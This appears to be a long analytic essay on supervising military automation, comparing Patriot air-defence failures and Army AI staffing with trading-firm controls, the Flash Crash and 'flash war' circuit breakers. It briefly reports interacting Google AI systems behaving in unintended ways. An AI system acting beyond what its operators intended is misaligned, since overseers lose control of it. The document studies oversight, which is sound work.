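A Patriot crew that sees its system misidentify an aircraft as a missile can hold fire, but it cannot change the software. The people who can mostly work for the manufacturer, often on another continent, under a contract managed by a government office. A trader may be able to talk in person to the designer of a malfunctioning algorithm, but a Patriot crew has to report the fault up its chain of command, and the correction has to come back through the same offices.

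### Hawley's irreversible waterfall

Hawley blames much of this distance on how the Pentagon develops weapons. Officials first write detailed requirements, then engineers build and test the system, soldiers try it in operational tests, and the services deploy it. Hawley calls the sequence an "irreversible waterfall" because information flows in only one direction, even when this causes problems later. Most serious evaluation happens just before formal review points, when the design is nearly finished. Programme offices, which focus mainly on the schedule and budget, seldom have the time or money to redesign it by then.

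Waterfall development suits automated systems particularly badly, because designers often cannot predict how well a crew will work with the automation. Hawley thinks they have to find out by trial and error, with a prototype and expert operators. In a waterfall process, the test results arrive when it is almost too late to use them, so crews in the field end up doing the trial and error. Hawley saw this with Patriot and again in the programmes for its successors.

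Questions from the field can also take a long time to reach a specialist. The e-mail that led to Hawley's study of the 2003 losses went from a general at Fort Bliss, Texas, to the Army Research Laboratory's representative there, then to the laboratory's director, who forwarded it to Hawley with the comment "???". Hawley received it in 2004, at least nine months after the first loss. As a psychologist, he could recommend changes to the software but not make them.

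### Fifteen days in February 1991

The Army has corrected Patriot much faster than that. During the 1991 Gulf War, the software had a small timing error that grew while a battery stayed switched on. The radar used the time to predict where an incoming missile would be next, so after 100 hours it was looking more than half a kilometre from the right place. The US General Accounting Office, which audited federal programmes for Congress, established the dates in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

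| Date in 1991 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 February | The Army's Patriot project office receives Israeli data that show the radar's aim shifting after 8 hours of continuous running |
| 16 February | The Army releases corrected software |
| 21 February | The project office warns crews about "very long run times" without saying how long that is |
| 25 February | A battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, running for over 100 hours, fails to track a Scud missile, which kills 28 American soldiers |
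| 26 February | The corrected software reaches Dhahran |

Engineers needed five days to correct the software, and the Army needed another ten to deliver it because it had to arrange wartime transport by air and road. The crew at Dhahran could have avoided the failure without the new software by restarting the system, which took about a minute and reset the clock. But they needed to be told how often to restart it, and the project office had not worked that out because it assumed nobody would leave a battery running for so long.

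The engineers understood the fault and the crews knew how long they left their batteries on, but nobody put the two facts together. Faster delivery would solve only part of this problem. A file can now cross the world in seconds, but somebody still has to test it, approve it and install it on every battery. (At Knight Capital, a technician missed one server out of eight.)

### Company engineers near the crews

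Armies have long kept manufacturers' field representatives at or near unit bases to diagnose faults, help soldiers with repairs and install approved software. This is roughly the support engineer's job, but representatives normally cannot change the code and have no authority to take a weapon out of use. They are probably most useful for reporting faults, since they can describe them in terms the designers understand. Armies and manufacturers rarely publish how many faults representatives report or how long the corrections take, so the results are hard to judge.

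Some companies send the developers themselves to work with soldiers. *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps worked with the makers of Maven Smart System, software that helps staff find and select targets. Company engineers attended the corps' exercises, watched soldiers use the software and changed it in response. The corps itself estimated that about 20 people, not counting the companies' engineers, could now match a targeting staff of some 2,000 in the Iraq war. Maven does not fire weapons by itself, so people would have a chance to catch the effects of a bad update before it hurt anyone.

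Drone makers and crews in Ukraine work together even more closely. Many crews talk directly to the companies that build their drones, and some units have workshops where soldiers change radios and settings themselves. Since 2025, units have also been able to earn points for confirmed hits and spend them on equipment on Brave1, a government online market, so a maker whose drones stop working loses orders quickly. American companies had to learn to work this way too. In April 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that drones from the Californian firm Skydio had done badly against Russian jamming. Skydio's staff went back to Ukraine repeatedly to hear from users before the company built its next model.

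Fast feedback from crews has not made these drones reliable. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, estimated in February 2025 that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's small first-person-view attack drones failed to reach their targets. The failure rate might well be higher without the feedback, because each side keeps changing its jamming, but nobody can test this. Ukraine can accept so many failures because the drones are cheap and carry no one. A crew can test a new version in combat and report back the next day, which would be too dangerous with an air defence battery that shares the sky with thousands of friendly flights.

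### Programmers in uniform

An army can also teach soldiers to write software, as the US Army Software Factory does. *Army Software Factory NCOs Become Warrant Officers*, from the military news service DVIDS, describes how units send in problems and a product office passes suitable ones to a small team of product managers, product designers, software engineers and platform engineers. The team talks to users before it writes anything. DJ Barroga, one of its designers, sometimes has to tell commanders that their soldiers have a completely different problem from the one the commanders described.

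The sergeants who became warrant officers in June 2026 had each spent 12 months training on a development team. The Army has created a software specialty for them, Functional Area 28, partly because it had been losing such people to industry. But the product office turns down problems with the Army's large central systems, because the Army already pays companies for those applications. The factory can write a planning tool for a battalion but would probably not be allowed to correct the software in the Patriot air defense system.

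James Long, then an infantry captain, wanted to involve ordinary junior leaders too. In *From Our Foxhole*, Long (2019) argued that when technologists and users work apart, technologists design solutions to problems they don't understand, without input from the users who do. He noted that Army Futures Command, which develops new equipment, had few posts for junior soldiers. He tried the role of product manager himself, in a forecasting tournament on Korean security with researchers from the University of Southern California. Even requirements that a user helps to write can go out of date within weeks, as happened in the tournament when the American, North Korean and South Korean leaders met at the border in June 2019. The meeting matched the intent of several of the tournament's questions but did not meet the definitions the team had written in April.

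Army Cyber Command has perhaps the shortest correction loop in the US Army. Its Task Force Lexington, a team of about ten, has been training AI agents since April 2026 for jobs such as data engineering and searching networks for intruders. People check the agents' work daily and retrain any agent that makes mistakes, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). TechRadar's *US Army’s AI agents are learning real cyber jobs* reports that commanders decide which tasks to delegate and had not let any agent accept operational risk by itself. The trainers, the operators and the people who can withdraw an agent's permissions thus all work for one command, so a correction needs no outside approval. Both articles rely on statements by the command's own general, and neither gives an error rate or mentions an outside monitor.

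### How many specialists the Army has

The US Army created a career field for AI officers, called 49B, on 31 October 2025. Officers could apply from 5 January to 6 February 2026, and those selected were due to change specialty by 1 October, according to DefenseScoop's *Army creates AI career field, pathway for officers to join* (2025). The US Army's *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers* (2025) says the officers will receive graduate-level training and then build, deploy and maintain AI systems, including robots. Neither source gives a target number of officers.

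Similar schemes are small. The U.S. Marine Corps' *FY26-2 Artificial Intelligence Fellowship Selection Results* (2026) lists three successful applicants. The Army has begun to recruit technology workers directly as lieutenants and captains for operational units, but it normally brings in fewer than 50 officers a year this way across all professions, including doctors, lawyers and chaplains (Task & Purpose's *The Army hopes to lure civilian tech workers by letting some join*). Keeping one specialist on duty around the clock in each of ten brigades would take about 52 people, at the 5.15 people per post calculated earlier.

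Keeping these specialists may be as hard as finding them. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, reports that the Army promoted only four of seven eligible graduates of its AI Scholar programme to major on time, or 57%, compared with more than 80% of captains normally. Seven people are too few to prove much, since even if each had an 80% chance of promotion, four or fewer would be promoted about 15% of the time. But the result may still discourage ambitious captains from specialising.

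Mario Roberts, chief AI officer for Army Intelligence, doubts that retraining can fill the gap. In an interview summarised in ExecutiveGov's *Army Intelligence’s CAIO Talks Military AI Workforce Gaps* (2026), he said that the Army's workforce doesn't yet have the skills needed to train, adjust and deploy models, and that these skills take time to develop. He admitted that the Army had recently deployed one model using an approach that turned out to be wrong for it.

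Two other groups mainly give advice. Robotics technicians tell commanders how best to use autonomous systems in operations, according to *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare* (Fletcher, 2026). They serve with brigades and special forces groups, close enough to the crews to hear about faults. The reservists of Detachment 201 are much further from the crews. They are senior technology executives who keep their civilian jobs and advise Army leaders part time. The Army commissioned four in 2025, from companies including Palantir and Meta, and three more in June 2026, as MeriTalk's *Army Commissions 3 More Tech Executives Into Executive Innovation Corps* reports. The first four have advised on munitions supply data and on strategy for autonomous systems. They may influence what the Army buys, but crews cannot call them for immediate help with a faulty radar track.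 Some of their employers also sell to the Army, so they are not fully independent on procurement.

### A workforce model without a monitor

The US National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress and the president, drew up a general model of the people the Pentagon would need. *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024), a joint paper by RUSI and the American non-profit Special Competitive Studies Project, applies the model to people who work with autonomous machines. The model has three technical roles (AI expert, AI developer and deployment specialist) and four non-technical ones (end user, tactical leader, strategic leader and support roles). The table matches these roles to the work a live system requires, as closely as their titles and brief descriptions allow.

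| Work on a live system | Nearest role in the model | What the model leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Running and watching it | End user | Whether the user may stop it without asking |
| Authorising its use and restart | Tactical or strategic leader | Who decides when the leader is out of reach |
| Keeping it running | Deployment specialist | Whether anyone is on call |
| Changing the software | AI developer or AI expert | How a crew's report reaches them |
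| Watching it independently | None | The whole job |

The "support roles" are posts in procurement, law and personnel, so none of them supervises a system. The end user comes closest to being a supervisor, but the model does not specify what that person may stop. The commission wanted to show whom the Pentagon should recruit and train, so it did not need to set out a chain of command. But a military that filled all seven roles could still have nobody who is both responsible for watching a system and free of any stake in keeping it running.

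Kaushal and colleagues suggest that the Navy's Aegis crews, who already write their system's rules, could train other end users. They also warn that fewer operators may not mean smaller armed forces, since repair and support work could grow with the number of machines. Their paper draws on three workshops with experts and practitioners, so these are informed judgments, not measurements.

### Where judgment comes from

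Automation can also remove the work through which supervisors develop their judgment. *Helping Humans and Computers Fight Together* (Bellotti, 2021) makes this argument about military intelligence, where junior analysts label images and enter data, and senior analysts use the results to work out what an enemy is doing. Serving personnel told Bellotti's company that analysts at each level had risen from the one below, and that hours of dull data entry had sharpened their judgment. If AI takes over the junior work, as planners tend to assume it should, the military will in time have no experienced people to promote.

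*Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams* (2024), by Ryseff, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, gives this some independent support. It cites experiments in which explanations from AI systems made people more likely to defer to the machine but did not make the teams more accurate. He reasons that an explanation shows how the machine reached its answer, not how to reach the right one. It is unnecessary for people who can already work out the right answer and only reassures those who can't, so a better display cannot replace expertise.

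Bellotti's own evidence is weaker because it comes from interviews with analysts, and people who rose through years of dull work have some reason to think it was worthwhile. A course of well-chosen difficult cases might teach the same judgment in less time. Bellotti also worked for Rebellion Defense, which sold software to defence and intelligence clients and recommended the combination of people and machines that she advocates. Her argument is still plausible, and it matches Bainbridge's worry about plant operators who had never run a plant by hand. An army could test it at little expense by automating the junior work in some units and comparing their analysts with those in other units five years later.

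Bellotti reports that when AI systems at Google began to share data and retrain on one another's output, they behaved in ways nobody had intended. Google responded by placing the employees who operated the systems alongside the researchers who developed them. She doesn't say how many people moved or how much failures decreased. Google could do this because it employed both groups, but an army that wanted to bring crews and designers together in the same way would usually need a contractor's consent.

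### Dependence on contractors

The US Army buys much of its newest software from companies. In October 2026 it announced contracts worth $93.6 million with nine firms for applications in its next command and control system (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*). The Army's right to change software it has bought depends largely on who paid to develop it. Under US procurement rules, the government normally gets unlimited rights to software it funded entirely, and much narrower rights to software a company developed at its own expense.

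Kaushal and colleagues note that military AI companies may aim for margins of up to 25% of costs, well above what defence contracts usually yield, and that governments make the work even less attractive by habitually insisting on owning the intellectual property. Even if the Army owned it, correcting a fault would still require the test equipment and people who understand the program, and those people often work for the manufacturer.

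Governments restrict where these people may go. The United States effectively kept the Pentagon's contractors out of Ukraine until November 2024, when it agreed to let a small number work there, well away from the front, repairing American equipment. Some of that equipment, including F-16 fighters and Patriot batteries, needed their expertise. Until then, Ukrainian crews had to rely on remote advice or send damaged equipment abroad. The laws of war add another limit, since civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. An engineer who repairs a radar at a rear base probably keeps that protection, but one who adjusts targeting software during an engagement may lose it.

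A commander can stop using a weapon but generally cannot order a company's engineer to change it. In the US system, that authority belongs to the contracting officer, who manages the agreement with the company. The company also may not be liable if the design kills someone. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military manufacturers from claims over design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. This is fair to a company that built what officials asked for, but it also gives the company a reason to keep to the approved specification when a crew reports that the specification was wrong. A quick correction therefore needs an official who is willing to approve the change and take responsibility for it.

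## Whether the trading model transfers to armed forces

A trading firm also needs a senior manager's approval before it substantially changes an algorithm. But the manager, developer and trader usually work for the same firm, which can decide in advance what each may do. An army might hope to get the same benefit by organising its people in the same way.

### The argument for borrowing

The case for copying trading firms has three premises and a conclusion:

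1. Trading firms and armed forces both run automated systems that act faster than people can and that fail rarely but badly.
2. Trading firms limit the damage by naming the people who own, run, repair and independently monitor each system.
3. Armed forces could create the same roles.
4. Armed forces could therefore limit the damage too.

Knight Capital's router and the Patriot batteries of 2003 show that this kind of failure occurs in both fields. It is less certain how much the roles help trading firms. Much of the evidence comes from firms that lacked one of the roles and lost money. Citigroup had two monitoring teams on duty in 2022, but its automatic blocks still provided nearly all the protection.

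Armed forces could create the posts, but posts that work in trading can fail in war. An independent monitor with a kill switch protects a trading firm because a firm with no open orders is usually fairly safe. A monitor who switched off an air defence battery during a missile attack could get people killed. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the conditions that make these roles useful in trading hold in war.

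*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) makes the strongest case against that premise. It is about machine learning, but much of its reasoning also applies to staffing. Commercial AI succeeds where companies have plenty of data, many chances to train their systems, and laws that everyone roughly obeys, whereas war is confusing and rare, and no authority stands above the two sides. According to the article, automation should work best in the most bureaucratic military tasks, such as logistics, administration and recruitment, and "military AI" is probably not a coherent category. The article recommends judging each task separately, which is good advice for staffing too.

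### Three military systems

A fixed air defence site protects one place, such as an airbase, and can fire automatically, as Patriot can. It has mains power, cables and a crew that can learn the local air traffic.

Targeting software at a headquarters sorts reports and images and recommends targets. Staff officers decide whether to attack each one, so the software is not strictly an autonomous decision system, but it comes close if busy officers approve whatever it recommends.

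A loitering weapon flies over an area until it finds a target, then attacks. If it has no radio link, nobody can call it back. Scharre and Sayler (2016) similarly describe fully autonomous weapons as ones that people program and launch, and that then choose their own targets over a wide area within preset parameters.

### Stopping when there is an enemy

After stopping an algorithm, a trading firm can usually hedge or sell the positions it still holds, but an air defence site can stop safely only while nobody is attacking it.

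A headquarters can switch off its targeting software and go back to working by hand if it still has the staff. One that cut its staff from 2,000 to 20, in line with the 18th Airborne Corps' estimate for Maven, would have about 1% of its former capacity when the software stopped. For a loitering weapon, designers have to build in the stop beforehand, such as a time limit after which the weapon disarms itself.

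Opponents can also cause a stop on purpose. This happens in markets too, where a firm's competitors may profit when it withdraws, and some traders deceive other people's algorithms. Navinder Singh Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to misleading markets in this way, as Borch (2016) recounts in *High-frequency Trading, Algorithmic Finance, and the Flash Crash*. The authorities could arrest Sarao, but an army that discovers its enemy's tricks can only adapt to them.

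Stopping rules that are prudent in trading can be dangerous in war. Tyler Capital stopped its algorithm when the firm could no longer see the algorithm's orders. If an air defence site followed the same rule, an enemy could stop it from firing by jamming its communications. Similarly, a decoy that makes a loitering weapon abort its attack saves the real target, at least until another weapon arrives. The enemy gains less from disrupting a headquarters, where a stop mostly causes delay. Armed forces need to keep their criteria for stopping secret, and crews need a quick way to reverse a stop.

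### Experts within reach

Military programmers have sometimes worked very close to the fighting. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* quotes the computer scientist David Parnas, who recalled that helicopters carried programmers to Navy ships and that debugging notes covered the walls of computer trucks used in Vietnam. He thought software became reliable only through such debugging. In the 1980s, he resigned from a panel advising on the Reagan administration's missile defence programme, partly because a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time to debug the software.

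An air defence crew faces the same problem on a smaller scale. If the contract required it, the manufacturer could keep a specialist on call to help between engagements, but a crew with ten seconds to decide has no time to call one. A headquarters is much better placed because engineers can work in the building, as Maven's makers did during exercises. The designers of the loitering weapon have no further role after launch.

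Communications follow a similar pattern. A fixed site can have several cables as well as radio, though the enemy will try to disrupt them. Those backups would have helped the crew that shot down the Tornado. A headquarters depends on data from many places but can keep working, more slowly, with less of it. The loitering weapon has no communications link.

Armed forces could change length of service most easily of all the conditions. They choose to move Patriot crews to other posts before the crews become proficient, and could let some people stay longer. A headquarters can also employ civilians who remain for years. With a loitering weapon, the people who need experience are those who choose its search area and targets, and they too may change posts before they learn how their earlier choices turned out.

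### Feedback and losses

Supervisors in trading get a lot of practice. An algorithm that makes 10,000 trades a day and gets one in 100 wrong gives them 100 mistakes a day to learn from. In 2003, all the Patriot batteries together engaged nine missiles in about a month. At that pace, a fault that affects one engagement in 100 would appear about once in 11 months of fighting.

Exercises can supply some of the missing practice, but their designers have to guess what the enemy will do. Parnas pointed out that fire-control software rests on assumptions about enemy weapons, and that the enemy can change some of those weapons' characteristics on the day of battle. Targeting software makes recommendations far more often than a battery fires, so its users get more practice. They do not always get feedback, because they may never find out who was in a building they attacked. A loitering weapon flies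 once and usually destroys its own records.

Supervision is also simpler when the losses are financial. A trading firm can set its tolerable loss as a single number, enforce that limit with software, and compensate the people it harms. An armed force has to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' lives and the risk of losing a battle. No single limit covers all of these, and some of the people who would be harmed never agreed to the risk.

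The last condition is that someone outside the firm, such as an exchange, can halt trading for everyone at once. No equivalent authority exists in war.

| Condition in trading | Fixed air defence site | Targeting software at a headquarters | Loitering weapon without a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping leads to a tolerable state | Only when nobody is attacking | Yes, if enough staff can work by hand | Only if designers have built in a safe ending |
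| Designers can be reached in minutes | Possible by contract, but too slow during an engagement | Yes, with engineers on site or on call | Not after launch |
| Communications hold | Usually, until the enemy attacks them | Mostly, and the work can go on more slowly without them | No |
| Live feedback is frequent | No | Partly, because the truth about a target may never arrive | No |
| Losses are mostly money | No | No, once somebody acts on a recommendation | No |
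| An outside body can halt everyone | No | No | No |
| Staff stay long enough to become expert | Rarely, but the armed force could change this | Possible, especially with civilian staff | Possible for the people who plan its missions |
| No opponent gains from a stop | No | Partly, because the gain is mostly delay | No |

Headquarters software is most like a trading firm, and the loitering weapon is least like one. This is a problem for the argument that the trading model transfers, because a headquarters, where a person already approves each attack, has the least need for an emergency stop. Fewer of the conditions for transfer are met where a machine acts alone and a mistake kills immediately.

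### What happened on 6 May 2010

The Flash Crash provides the best evidence both for and against the comparison with trading. The official account comes from the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets.

According to the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion in total, at 2:32 p.m. The group used an algorithm set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas the group had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts on an earlier occasion, when it traded partly by hand.

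High-frequency traders, whose algorithms can buy and sell within fractions of a second, were probably the first buyers. They soon began passing contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. The selling algorithm counted all of this trading as volume. At its 9% rate, it would sell another 2,430 contracts in response to a volume of 27,000, about 12 times as many as the high-frequency traders had added to their holdings.

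At 2:45:28 p.m., software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in these futures for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no order could go through (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). The price steadied when trading resumed, and then rose. CME Group, which owns the exchange, points out that share prices kept falling in the stock market, which had no such mechanism. CME Group has an interest in praising its own software, but the CFTC and SEC also found that selling pressure eased during the pause.

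Many trading firms' systems had paused as well, because prices had moved past preset limits. The pauses were meant to give traders and risk managers time to work out whether their data were wrong, how much they had lost and whether the exchanges would later cancel their trades. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. A significant number of firms left the market. Others went back to trading by hand but could cover only some of their shares, because volume had risen almost tenfold. With so few buyers and sellers left, some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000.

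Each firm's pause was reasonable by itself, but together the pauses made the market worse. The people who took over understood little of what was happening, and there were too few of them to replace the machines. An armed force that relies on crews to take over when automation fails could have the same problem, particularly if it has cut those crews because the automation works well.

Armed forces could not end a crisis the way the exchanges ended the crash, because two armies do not send their missiles through a shared computer and nobody can cancel a strike afterwards. The exchange could stop everyone because every order in those futures passed through its computers. After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Regulators then extended the idea of a pause to individual shares. FOW's *Circuit breakers come into force on US stocks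 and options* reports that the SEC described a proposed five-minute pause across the whole market, and that its chair, Mary Schapiro, said the new rules would make all venues pause together.

Borch doubts the Flash Crash deserves its fame. Its real economic effects seem to have been limited and much less serious than those of the 1987 crash, and people still disagree about what caused it. Borch thinks it attracts attention partly because it fits old fears about technology and crowds. The crash is therefore a poor basis for estimating how much damage runaway automation does, but it is still a clear example of automated systems interacting faster than their supervisors could follow. The damage may have been small partly because the exchanges could pause trading and cancel trades.

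### Scharre and the "flash war"

Paul Scharre has done much to spread the comparison with finance. He is a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. In Foreign Policy (2018), he warned of a "flash war" and noted that battlefields lack the circuit breakers that regulators have imposed on markets.

Two booksellers on Amazon provided a harmless example of such a spiral. Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* describes how one seller's algorithm always set its price for a textbook at 1.27059 times the other's, while the other seller's algorithm set its price at 0.9983 times the first's. Each round therefore multiplied the price by about 1.268. At that rate, a $100 book would take about 52 rounds to reach $23.6 million, the price the textbook eventually reached. Neither algorithm was malfunctioning, so a supervisor who checked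 only one of them against its instructions would have found nothing wrong.

The essay describes a hypothetical case in which the same thing happens between two countries whose computer defences automatically counterattack. People in one country might notice the spiral and want to stop. But the country that stops first leaves itself exposed, and neither side can trust the other to follow. A supervisor with a working off switch may therefore have good reason not to use it.

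Scharre's main report on the subject, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), argues that autonomous weapons could become uncontrollable in real conditions, where designs fail and enemies hack or deceive the weapons, according to Markoff's *Report Cites Dangers of Autonomous Weapons* (2016). Hawley, the Army's Patriot expert, commented on Scharre's report. Testing can protect a system only against known risks, so Defense One (2015) proposed "human circuit breakers", people who halt a system when it begins to fail.

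In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Scharre accepts that autonomous weapons may make sense for some battlefield tasks. His main concern is escalation. A commander can tell soldiers to defend themselves without starting a war, and they will do their best to apply this vague order. He is not confident that a machine would understand the consequences in the same way. He also expects competition to push armies towards faster decisions, and does not know how anyone could limit the speed of war.

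Scharre also uses Knight Capital as a warning. A review published by AI and Faith quotes him on the danger of using an autonomous system when the stakes are high, "especially with no ability for humans to intervene". The quotation does not quite fit the case, because Knight's engineers did intervene and made things worse. The case better supports giving people clear authority to stop a system than merely having them present.

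Other writers doubt that people could act as circuit breakers at all. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, suggests that combining people and machines would not by itself prevent unintended harm. In a short story by three US officers (Price, Walker and Wiley, 2018), a flash war between the United States and China ends in a limited nuclear exchange, although neither side has used fully autonomous weapons. The story proves nothing, but real headquarters that rely on software for advice could also escalate quickly, even if people approve every step.

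The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* also argues that human oversight may only delay escalation, because commanders under time pressure will defer to the machine. It was written by Kyle Brown, who commands an infantry battalion, Julian Gould, a mathematician who used to work in finance, and Jesse Hamilton, who has been both a bond trader and an artilleryman. They propose an international treaty that would put a circuit breaker into every country's military AI. The circuit breaker would measure escalation by such things as the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon. If escalation rose too fast, all sides' systems would pause or reduce their attacks but continue surveillance.

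This would supply the missing outside halt, but it is hard to see how it would work. An exchange runs its circuit breaker on its own computers, whereas a treaty's would sit inside each army's software, where a government could disable it without outsiders noticing. Both sides would also have to accept the same measure of escalation during a fight. The three authors concede that a pause could favour an aggressor that takes what it wants without triggering the breaker. A country could still put such limits on its own systems, which would at least keep it from making the spiral worse.

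*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* raises a more basic doubt about whether anyone can build systems reliable enough to fight a flash war. It predicts that military AI will disappoint and that wars will become longer and harder on civilians. Some of its 2023 claims about what AI cannot do now look wrong, but wars are still rare and enemies still adapt. An unreliable system can still escalate a conflict, so this doubt only partly answers Scharre.

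The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* observes that military commanders have their own incentive to keep a human fail-safe, because an autonomous weapon could kill friendly troops much faster than people would.

### Settling the balance of errors beforehand

If people cannot reliably correct a machine during a fight, they can try to make the important decisions earlier. Michael Santoro, a professor of management, defends this view in an article for the Modern War Institute. In his example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, but any given white van may be carrying explosives or be harmless. A cautious system will miss real threats, an aggressive one will attack innocent people, and no system can eliminate both risks.

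Santoro thinks commanders should decide how to balance these errors before the system goes into use, because operators under stress will decide inconsistently. The operators would still watch the system for signs of a general breakdown, such as a change in the pattern of its attacks, but they would not be expected to correct individual decisions. Trading firms divide the work similarly when the risk department sets limits and live monitors watch the totals.

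A simple calculation shows what the commanders would have to decide. Let *q* be the probability that an approaching aircraft is friendly or civilian, *F* the number of people aboard if it is, and *H* the number of people a real missile would kill. If the aim is only to save lives, the crew should hold fire when *q* × *F* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *H*, which means:

q > H / (H + F)

Suppose an air-defence crew must decide whether to fire at what may be a missile that would kill 28 people, as the Scud at Dhahran did. If the target might instead be a friendly jet with two people aboard, like the Tornado, the crew minimizes expected deaths by holding fire only if it is at least 93% sure that the target is the jet (28 / 30). If the target might instead be an airliner carrying 290 people, like the one the Vincennes shot down, a 9% probability that it is the airliner is enough to justify holding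 fire (28 / 318). The calculation counts all lives equally and ignores the law's special protection of civilians, which would lower the threshold for the airliner further.

No crew could work this out in ten seconds, which supports Santoro's view. But the right answer changes tenfold depending on what is likely to be in the sky, so somebody has to keep the settings up to date. The Patriot criteria that matched the Tornado had also been set in advance, and nobody had narrowed them for Iraq, as an Aegis crew should do for a new region.

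Santoro considers the objection that combat is too varied for any system to learn from past data. He replies that if a situation is too strange for the system, a frightened operator with the same information will probably do no better. This is convincing when the operator has only the same information, but Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983, had more. His early-warning system reported five American nuclear missiles. In Scharre's telling, Petrov knew the system was new and thought a real attack would be much larger. He called the radar operators, who could see nothing, and told his superiors the system was malfunctioning.

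Petrov later said he had thought the chances that the warning was real were about even, so he was lucky as well as sensible. People remember him because he was right. The crew of the Vincennes also went against what their system showed, but they were wrong. An override is worth having mainly when the person has a separate source of information, which an armed force can arrange in advance.

Critics also object that nobody will answer for a death if a committee made the decision years earlier. Santoro replies that everyone in the chain is accountable, but to different degrees. Military law already distinguishes honest mistakes from negligence and intentional wrongdoing, and he wants to extend these distinctions to the people who design, buy and approve a system. That would be fair, but American manufacturers' legal protection makes it difficult, and it is easier to blame the crew who were there.

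Santoro's plan also requires enough events for operators to notice a pattern. In 2003, US Patriot units made two errors in 11 engagements. A system with a true error rate of 5% would do at least that badly about one time in ten, so an operator watching for a breakdown could not have told from the record whether Patriot was failing or unlucky. The plan suits targeting software better, because such software produces far more decisions to compare.

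### What carries over

Some of the trading firm's arrangements do not depend on a safe point at which to stop or a helpful exchange. For example, every system can have a named owner who answers for its settings. An officer responsible for a battery's classification criteria would have had good reason to ask whether they were right for Iraq. Because military postings are short, owners need to hand over properly when they change jobs.

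Independent challenge also carries over, though its timing depends on the system. At an air defence site, someone outside the battery with a separate view of the airspace could tell the crew that a track looks friendly. Unlike the person who monitors a trader, this challenger should not be able to switch off the whole site alone. At a headquarters, a reviewer who does not report to the targeting staff could check a sample of recommendations and how quickly officers approved them. For a loitering weapon, the challenge has to come before launch.

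Preset limits matter most for the loitering weapon, because nothing else restrains it after launch. They can restrict where it searches, how long it flies and what it may attack. A battery could have a limit on how many missiles it fires automatically before a person must confirm that the attack is real. But an enemy who discovers that limit could use decoys to reach it, whereas a trading firm's loss limit rarely faces a deliberate attack.

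Staged release works less well for armed forces than for trading firms. A firm can start with 100 shares in the real market, while an armed force can start with exercises and quiet areas, where no enemy is trying to defeat the system. A small trial in combat lets the enemy study the weapon before it is widely used. Staged release still catches ordinary faults, such as an air-defence battery that misidentifies friendly aircraft.

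Incident review carries over best because reviewers have time to do it. Armed forces already investigate deaths. They could learn more by also investigating near misses, which are more common, and by adding the findings to crews' training. Before 2003, the Army failed to add the findings from its Patriot tests to crews' training.

Other trading arrangements do not transfer to armed forces. During an attack, a crew cannot wait for a designer to diagnose a fault, and it cannot stop every time it loses communication. Nobody can halt both sides or reverse a strike. If an armed force copied the trading firm's roles without replacing these protections, the people in those roles would have much less power to prevent harm than their counterparts at the firm.

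The five habits that Min and Borch recommend to trading firms come partly from research on naval aircraft carriers, so some of these lessons began in the armed forces. But a carrier's deck crew launches and lands aircraft many times a day and gets frequent feedback, as a trading desk does. The habits may therefore suit both of them better than a missile crew that waits months for a real target.

No study appears to have given some military units a trading firm's roles and compared them with other units. The US Army's trial of a battalion fire coordination centre in 2005 and 2006 came closest, but the unit was learning new software at the same time, so the trial does not show whether the extra people helped.

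An army could run a better test in simulators by giving half the crews an independent monitor with a separate radar picture. Suppose 18% of engagements without a monitor were against friendly aircraft, as in 2003, and the monitor cut this to 9%. Each group would need about 220 independent engagements for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. That is 20 times as many as US Patriot units fought in the 2003 war, but simulator crews could complete them in a few weeks.
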